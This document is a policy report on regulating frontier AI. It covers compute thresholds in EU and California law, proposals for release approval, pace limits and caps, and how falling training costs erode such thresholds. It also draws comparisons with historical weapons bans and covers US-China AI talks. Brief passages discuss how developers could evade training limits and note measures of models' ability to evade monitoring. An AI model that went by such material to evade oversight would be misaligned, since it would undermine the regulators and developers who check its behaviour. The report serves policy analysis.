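The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, look for and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

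California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model above the threshold. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims.

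New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may soon require more than disclosure. The governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it trains a model.

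### Proposals for approval, pace and caps

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

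Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July 2026 version set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, combines approval with a limit on the pace of AI development. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

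Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But he wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human help. Under his proposal, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

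Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The newspaper attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic's lobbying has also been more cautious than the essay. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises a draft bill that the company circulated to lawmakers for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

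Another way to slow progress is to limit the share of its computing that a company uses to make its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which that share falls from 66% to 20%, which would leave capability research with less than a third of its former computing. The company could use the rest for other work, including serving customers.

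Outright caps have the least official support. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act in California in December 2026. It would cap the computing that large developers use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. But a company with better methods could still build a more capable system within the same cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, proposed a stricter limit in November 2025. Its draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

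Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a voluntary alternative, which Kaplan (2026) recounts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

### Why laws count training operations

A developer trains a language model by having it predict text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For the first stage, pretraining, a common approximation is six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, processed. A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold.

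Lawmakers use the number of computing operations in training as a stand-in for a model's capability because they want rules to apply before a dangerous model exists. Nobody can test a model before it is built, but the company has to plan its computing in advance. Operations are also easier to measure than danger, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

Compute is linked to capability because more compute has reliably produced better models when developers kept their methods the same. As methods improve, the same compute produces more capable models, so a fixed compute threshold gradually corresponds to a higher level of capability.

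### Evidence that the measure is slipping

This change is hard to measure over many years with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, because the best models soon score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) uses a statistical method to put models and tests on a single scale, even if the models never took the same tests. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching the same capability a year later takes about a sixth as much training compute.

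In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. The operation counts include reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

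California's law does not count a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, so a company could release one of the most capable models in the world without the report that the law requires for frontier models. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company would not have to. The EU threshold is ten times lower and may well cover the same models, though Anthropic has not said how far below 10²⁶ each one fell.

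Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as an alternative. It captures improvements in methods as well as compute, but not what reinforcement learning adds later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

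Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems. These methods measure the danger more directly, but most require an existing model, so they can't fully replace a threshold that applies before training.

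### What sixfold a year means

If a capability needs C operations today and methods improve g-fold each year, it will need C/gᵗ operations after t years. The table starts from a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations. The sixfold rate is from Ho and colleagues. The other two are from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which estimated that methods improve about threefold a year for language models and tenfold every two to five years for several kinds of AI. The last column uses the slow end of that range, tenfold every five years.

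| Years from now | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could reach the capability without crossing the EU threshold after about 15 months. This would take 25 months at the threefold rate and five years at the slowest rate. Even the proposed treaty's much lower cap of 10²⁴ operations would stop blocking the capability after about two and a half years at the sixfold rate. By the end of the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, the capability would need only about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations at that rate.

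The threshold also loosens for the largest developers. After three years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, a company that stayed just under 10²⁶ operations could build a model that would take about 2 × 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, or 216 times as many.

Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If better methods cut the operations needed for the same capability sixfold each year, the run costs $23 million a year later. After three years it costs about $640,000, and 1,000 chips can finish it in two weeks. These figures cover only the final training run. A developer must also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and must know the better methods, which leading companies often keep secret.

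### Open-weight models and the price of use

The trained parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run a capable model without paying to train one. A rule on training compute can bind the company that made the model, but it has little effect on people who already have a copy.

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, and the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2024 that open-weight models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months on its own index of capabilities. The two estimates used different methods, which may account for part of the change. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the best closed ones.

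A lag this short also affects limits on pace. If a 90-day wait delayed a leading company's next model by the full 90 days, rivals three months behind that weren't bound by the rule could close most of the gap. The real delay would probably be shorter, because Amodei's rule would still let engineers and older models work on the next model.

The price of running a model of a given capability has fallen even faster than the compute needed to train one. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The price fell about 286-fold in 23 months, or roughly 19-fold a year. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the task and performance level.

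Both figures are more than a year old, and prices reflect competition as well as cost. Price per token is also an incomplete measure, because newer models often generate far more tokens on hard problems. Even so, cheaper use makes a capability available to people who could never afford to train a model.

### Reasons for caution

Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves differ widely. A threefold annual gain compounds to 27-fold over three years, and a sixfold gain to 216-fold. Neither rate is certain to continue. Developers may run out of easy improvements, and some improvements may work only in large training runs. However, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which could raise the rate.

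Anthropic's disclosure also covers most, but not all, of its models. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's largest models, including Claude Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ to match it. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most recent gains, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

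The strongest counterpoint is that companies with the most computing power can use the same better methods, so by the time a capability becomes cheap, they have moved on to something stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. A threshold that covers only the newest and largest models can therefore still give governments early warning of what cheaper models will soon be able to do.

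How reassuring this is depends on the danger. If attackers use last year's model to look for software flaws, defenders with this year's model may already have fixed them. But a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would be just as dangerous even if a better model existed. For dangers like that, the absolute level of capability matters, and the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

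A regulator who wanted to keep the threshold at a constant level of capability would have to lower it every year. Under the sixfold estimate, California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 2.8 × 10²⁴ within two years, and it would then cover many more developers. Much milder proposals already draw objections about the cost to developers. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations was about 100 times below the level of leading models and would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

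Sacks has a point about the burden, but most of Anthropic's recent models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Even a 100-fold gap would close in about two and a half years at the sixfold rate. California's technology department must start recommending updates to the state's definition of a frontier model by January 2027, so it will have to choose whether the definition should follow the largest developers or a fixed level of danger.

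## What the weapons record implies for AI capability limits

The case for expecting limits on AI capability to last, even as the capability gets cheaper, has four steps:

- Some weapons bans lasted although any army could afford the weapon.
- AI capability is becoming affordable in a similar way.
- The conditions that kept those bans alive also hold for AI.
- So a limit on AI capability can survive the fall in its cost.

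The five bans don't support the claim that bans weaken once the weapons are cheap, so they don't show that limits on AI capability must fail. Those limits could still fail for other reasons.

### Testing the steps

The bans on certain bullets and on blinding lasers support the claim that bans on affordable weapons can last, though armies had little use for either weapon. The mine ban also lasted for a while, with no state leaving the treaty for a quarter of a century.

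The comparison between AI and cheap weapons is looser. The entry cost of AI is falling, whereas mines were cheap from the start and an effective gas programme never became cheap. Laser prices fell, but few armies wanted to use lasers to blind people. None of the five weapons was both highly valued and much cheaper after its ban than before, but limits on AI face that combination.

The bans also cover a kind of object, while most AI limits cover an amount of computing. A mine that was illegal in 1999 is still illegal, but the models allowed under a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year, so the threshold restricts less over time unless regulators lower it.

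Morrow attributed the good record on gas partly to commanders' control over whether soldiers get any. A company has similar control over an AI model while the model's weights (its trained parameters) stay on the company's own servers, but it loses that control once someone publishes or steals them.

### Scoring AI limits on the same predictors

The table applies five predictors from the weapons cases to the four kinds of AI limit. It also scores a rule that the US and Chinese leaders discussed in November 2026, under which humans must make major military decisions. A score of 2 means the predictor favours a lasting limit, and 0 means it counts against one. For comparison, the table includes the blinding laser ban, which eroded least, and the mine ban, which tied for the most erosion. Like the earlier scores, these are rough judgements.

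| | Little value given up | Good substitute | Few users outside | Fear of a reply | Visible breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AI: duties above a threshold | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| AI: approval before release | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| AI: limit on pace | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| AI: outright cap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
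| AI: human decision in war | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A company that must test and report gives up little because it can still build and sell its model, whereas a cap would take away its most valuable product. Most of these limits also do not cover every capable developer. An American approval law, for example, would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that Americans could download.

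Fear of retaliation gives AI limits modest support at best. If one country broke a limit on the pace of AI development, its rival could resume work quickly. But Britain took five months to respond in kind to Germany's chlorine attack in 1915, and that delay did not decide the war. If a five-month lead in AI could decide a contest, the threat that a rival would catch up later would not deter anyone.

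Adding the columns gives each predictor the same weight, which is arbitrary. Visibility did not predict how long the five bans lasted, and without that column the score for approval before release falls from 4 to 2, the same as for a cap.

Each AI limit has a different nearest relative among the weapons bans:

- **Approval before release** has the same form as the laser protocol, which lets a state build and store the weapon but not use or transfer it. It lacks the protocol's main advantage, that hardly anyone wanted the weapon.
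- **An outright cap** most resembles the mine treaty. It forbids making and holding something useful while a feared rival may stay outside.
- **A human decision in war** is closest to the ban on expanding bullets. It restricts only conduct, outsiders can rarely prove a breach, and armies can do most of the same work lawfully.
- **Duties above a threshold** fit none of the five, since they forbid nothing. The nearest parallel is the part of the Chemical Weapons Convention that makes factories report their chemicals.
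- **A limit on pace** fits none of them either. The naval treaties of the 1920s come closer, because they regulated how much each side could build.

Another weakness of compute limits is that the threshold is arbitrary. Paul Scharre, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought the strongest limits were "qualitative and not a matter of degree". "No gas" is such a limit. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is precise, but nothing changes at that point, so a government has no obvious reason to stop there instead of at twice the figure.

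### How monitoring of training would work

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes what an agreement between the United States and China to monitor AI training might look like. Both states would require developers to declare in advance any training run above a set size. Carrying out such a run without declaration and monitoring would be a breach.

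For monitoring, the parties would keep inventories of advanced chips, so that they knew roughly how much computing each side could do. Satellites and power records would help locate large data centres. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of big clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly run secretariat would compare those records with the inventories and ask for access when they did not match. Later, the chips might supply cryptographic proof of what they had done without revealing how the developer trained the model.

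Very large training runs suit this approach because they are hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 35,000 American homes.

A smaller run of 10²⁴ operations, the threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, needs only about 320 chips and 450 kilowatts over the same period, so it could be done in an ordinary commercial building. A regulator who lowered the threshold each year to keep up with better methods would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

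Developers could also evade limits by hiding a site or dividing a training run among companies or countries. Daley treats better training methods as a separate problem, because a developer who uses them may break no rule. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by using more computing power for each answer. Daley therefore regards training compute as a useful warning sign for now, not a permanent measure of capability.

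Scharre and Lamberth considered other ways to verify limits on military AI. Inspectors could examine a weapon's software, but its owner could update it as soon as they left. States could instead limit features that outsiders can see, such as a drone's size, or regulate how an autonomous ship behaves near other vessels. Neither option would help much with a general-purpose model in a data centre, which leaves computing as the most practical thing to watch. Hickey (2024), who wrote *The GPT Dilemma* at OpenAI, similarly argues that data, algorithms and computing all serve civilian and military ends, but that computing offers the most promising way to tell the two apart.

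### Why a better monitor can make a deal harder

Daley mainly argues that better monitoring can make an agreement less likely. The argument starts from the conflict between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described. The same data centre may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector checking whether a run stayed below the threshold may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are.

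AI makes this worse because it can infer more from the same data. Records of chip use look harmless alone, but combined with power consumption, hiring and satellite images, they might reveal when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspected state also has to worry about what future systems will infer from the data it hands over today.

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and how many inspections were enough to settle the doubt was a political judgment. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects the same problem with AI. A state that fears spying will restrict access, domestic opponents will use the remaining doubt to demand more certainty, and greater certainty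 will require more access.

The earlier example of two rivals bargaining over 100 points shows how better monitoring can prevent a deal. Inspectors there caught 60% of cheating, which was enough to keep B from cheating, and what they learned improved A's prospects by 5 points. The two sides' claims totaled 98 points, so a deal was possible. If new software raises detection to 90% but also raises A's gain from the visits to 8 points, the extra detection achieves nothing, because B was already complying. But the value to A of exploiting its knowledge rises to 0.9 × 73 = 65.7 points. Adding B's 25 points and the current year's 10 brings the claims to 100.7, so no division of the 100 points can satisfy both sides.

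Stronger monitoring can also widen the room for agreement. If the old monitor had caught only 30% of cheating, B would have cheated, and better software could have made a deal possible as long as A's gain stayed below about 7 points. So Daley is right that stronger monitoring can narrow the room for agreement, but whether it does depends on whether detection or secrecy was the original obstacle.

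Daley's remedy is to design the system to report only whether the inspected party is complying, and to let that party check what the monitors collected and kept. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. Its inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. No comparable measurement exists for what an AI model can do. Researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure on six narrow verification tasks, but Daley concedes that these tests don't prove the approach would work against a hostile state.

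### Where AI differs from the five weapons

The most serious difference is that AI models are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive costing a few hundred dollars at most. A 10-gigabit connection can send it in about 13 minutes. Running the model takes far more expensive hardware, though people can rent it by the hour. Governments destroyed 55 million mines, but nobody can reliably destroy every copy of a published model. Detecting a training run after it has finished may therefore be too late, and Daley wants monitoring to continue during training.

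AI also has far more civilian value than any of the five weapons. Hickey points out that a model trained to help with medical diagnosis could be adapted to sort casualties on a battlefield. Civilian value doesn't rule out a ban, since the chemical weapons convention regulates chemicals by their purpose and monitors industry. But sarin has almost no civilian use, whereas the most capable AI models are also the most useful commercially.

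A lead in AI could also be decisive. A comparison with nuclear technology in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection notes that extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops helping. Daley's agreement assumes that neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. A country that expected its own lead to become permanent would have no reason to accept monitoring.

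Other differences favour control. Advanced chips, unlike mines, depend on very few suppliers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading chips. Scharre and Lamberth note that in 2020 the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the American equipment used to make them.

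Few companies can train the most capable models, and most of them are in the United States or China, so an agreement on frontier training could begin with those two governments. The mine treaty, by contrast, needed more than a hundred governments and still lacked the most important ones.

These advantages apply mainly to the newest models. Within months, open-weight models come close to matching them, and the group a limit must cover grows from a handful of companies to anyone with enough hardware. A limit would therefore be easiest to enforce on the newest models and would become harder to enforce as each capability aged.

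Export controls keep advanced chips in fewer hands, but Scharre and Lamberth warn that they can also push a country to build its own industry. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, as Chinese companies try to develop their own. Bessent thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will no longer be able to count China's chips by tracking exports.

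### Positions on an agreement

Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is infeasible, and compare it to pledging in the late 19th century not to use any industrial technology in war. They think limits on particular uses may be possible, especially if the rule concerns a weapon's purpose, as the ban on lasers designed to blind does. Their view fits the weapons record well, but it is a weaker guide to capability limits, because a general model has no single purpose to forbid.

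Those who want to slow development disagree about how far to go. Amodei's proposed wait between models would let development continue, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop it at a level well below today's best systems. The institute's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, which addresses the main weakness of a fixed cap. But research needs much less computing than a frontier run, so the restriction would be harder to verify than the cap.

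Daley proposes less than either, an exchange of warnings that lets both sides keep building. It would not limit any capability, but a government that rejected a cap might accept it because it requires so little. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, also suggest starting with measures that build confidence through openness instead of limits. They doubt that it is time for AI arms control, since countries are still working out what they want from the technology.

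Some doubt that any such deal would bind the states that matter. Christopher Ford, who ran nonproliferation policy at the US State Department in the first Trump administration, argued in 2020 against a new treaty banning autonomous weapons, on the grounds that the laws of war already applied to them. He also warned repeatedly that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" moves civilian technology into its armed forces. If that is right, a promise by China to limit only military AI would achieve little, and monitoring would have to cover civilian companies too, which would bring the exposure that Daley describes.

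The weapons record partly supports the sceptics, because Syria and Russia both cheated under inspection. It also suggests that their remedy has drawbacks. Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under a treaty. It later broke that treaty, but with far smaller quantities, and without the treaty it might have kept all 40,000 tonnes.

The positions differ most over how much a lead matters. Someone who expects it to be temporary can see warnings and pauses as precautions that sacrifice little, while someone who expects the winner to keep it will see the same measures as helping the other side.

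### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to limit AI capabilities. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. Days later, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), match closely, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and China's State Council uses "AI".

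Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit them to slowing development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was not clear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

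Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He did not define "major", so each side can decide what the promise covers.

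Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China has reasons to want both safeguards and speed. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum on the leaders' earlier summit, argues that China fears American cyber tools it cannot obtain but also hopes AI agents will let it leap ahead.

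The incident channel could still matter. An army that can't tell what has happened may assume the worst, as with unidentified gas, and a prompt explanation reduces that risk. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Terms the record bears on

The bullets declaration defined the banned bullets by their construction, which made the ban easy to apply but left equally harmful designs legal. A compute threshold has the same strength and weakness. The chemical convention avoided this problem by defining weapons broadly, by purpose, and using lists of chemicals to decide what inspectors would routinely check. An AI agreement could similarly define the dangerous abilities it aimed to prevent and use a compute threshold only to decide which models needed testing. The tests would have to be able to detect those abilities, and developers might dispute the results.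 The laser protocol is also a reason to leave a lawful substitute, so that complying means giving up less.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of chemicals 22 years after it took effect. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions hold review conferences every five years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given AI capability would fall 7,776-fold in five years, and even a threefold annual gain would cut it 243-fold. An AI limit would therefore need review at least yearly. The default matters as much as the review date, because members who disagree will usually leave a rule unchanged. A computing threshold that fell automatically unless members voted to keep it would track the same capability more closely, but it would cover more developers each year.

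The mine treaty went ahead without Russia, and neighbours of Russia later gave its absence as a reason to leave. An AI cap without either the United States or China would probably fail sooner. Both would have to belong from the start, and countries that make chips or host large data centres would have to cooperate. But requiring too many members can stop a treaty from taking effect. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force. A participation clause like the one in the bullets declaration would also be a risk, since that declaration stopped binding its members in a war once a single outsider joined the fighting.

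The mine treaty requires six months' notice and bars states from leaving during a war, which encouraged threatened states to leave early. Those that left then had to rebuild their stocks, and Finland doesn't expect to produce mines until 2028, almost three years after giving notice. That delay gives other countries time to respond. A country leaving an AI limit would already have chips and engineers working on commercial models, so it could start a forbidden training run at once. If the notice period were 90 days, the country could prepare openly during it and finish a 90-day run within six months of announcing its departure. A longer notice period would help, as would continued monitoring for a year or more after the limits lapse. Neither could stop a government from leaving if it believed its survival was at stake, so the agreement should also let members respond to a breach in steps, such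 as more inspections or reduced market access, before anyone has to choose between obeying and leaving.
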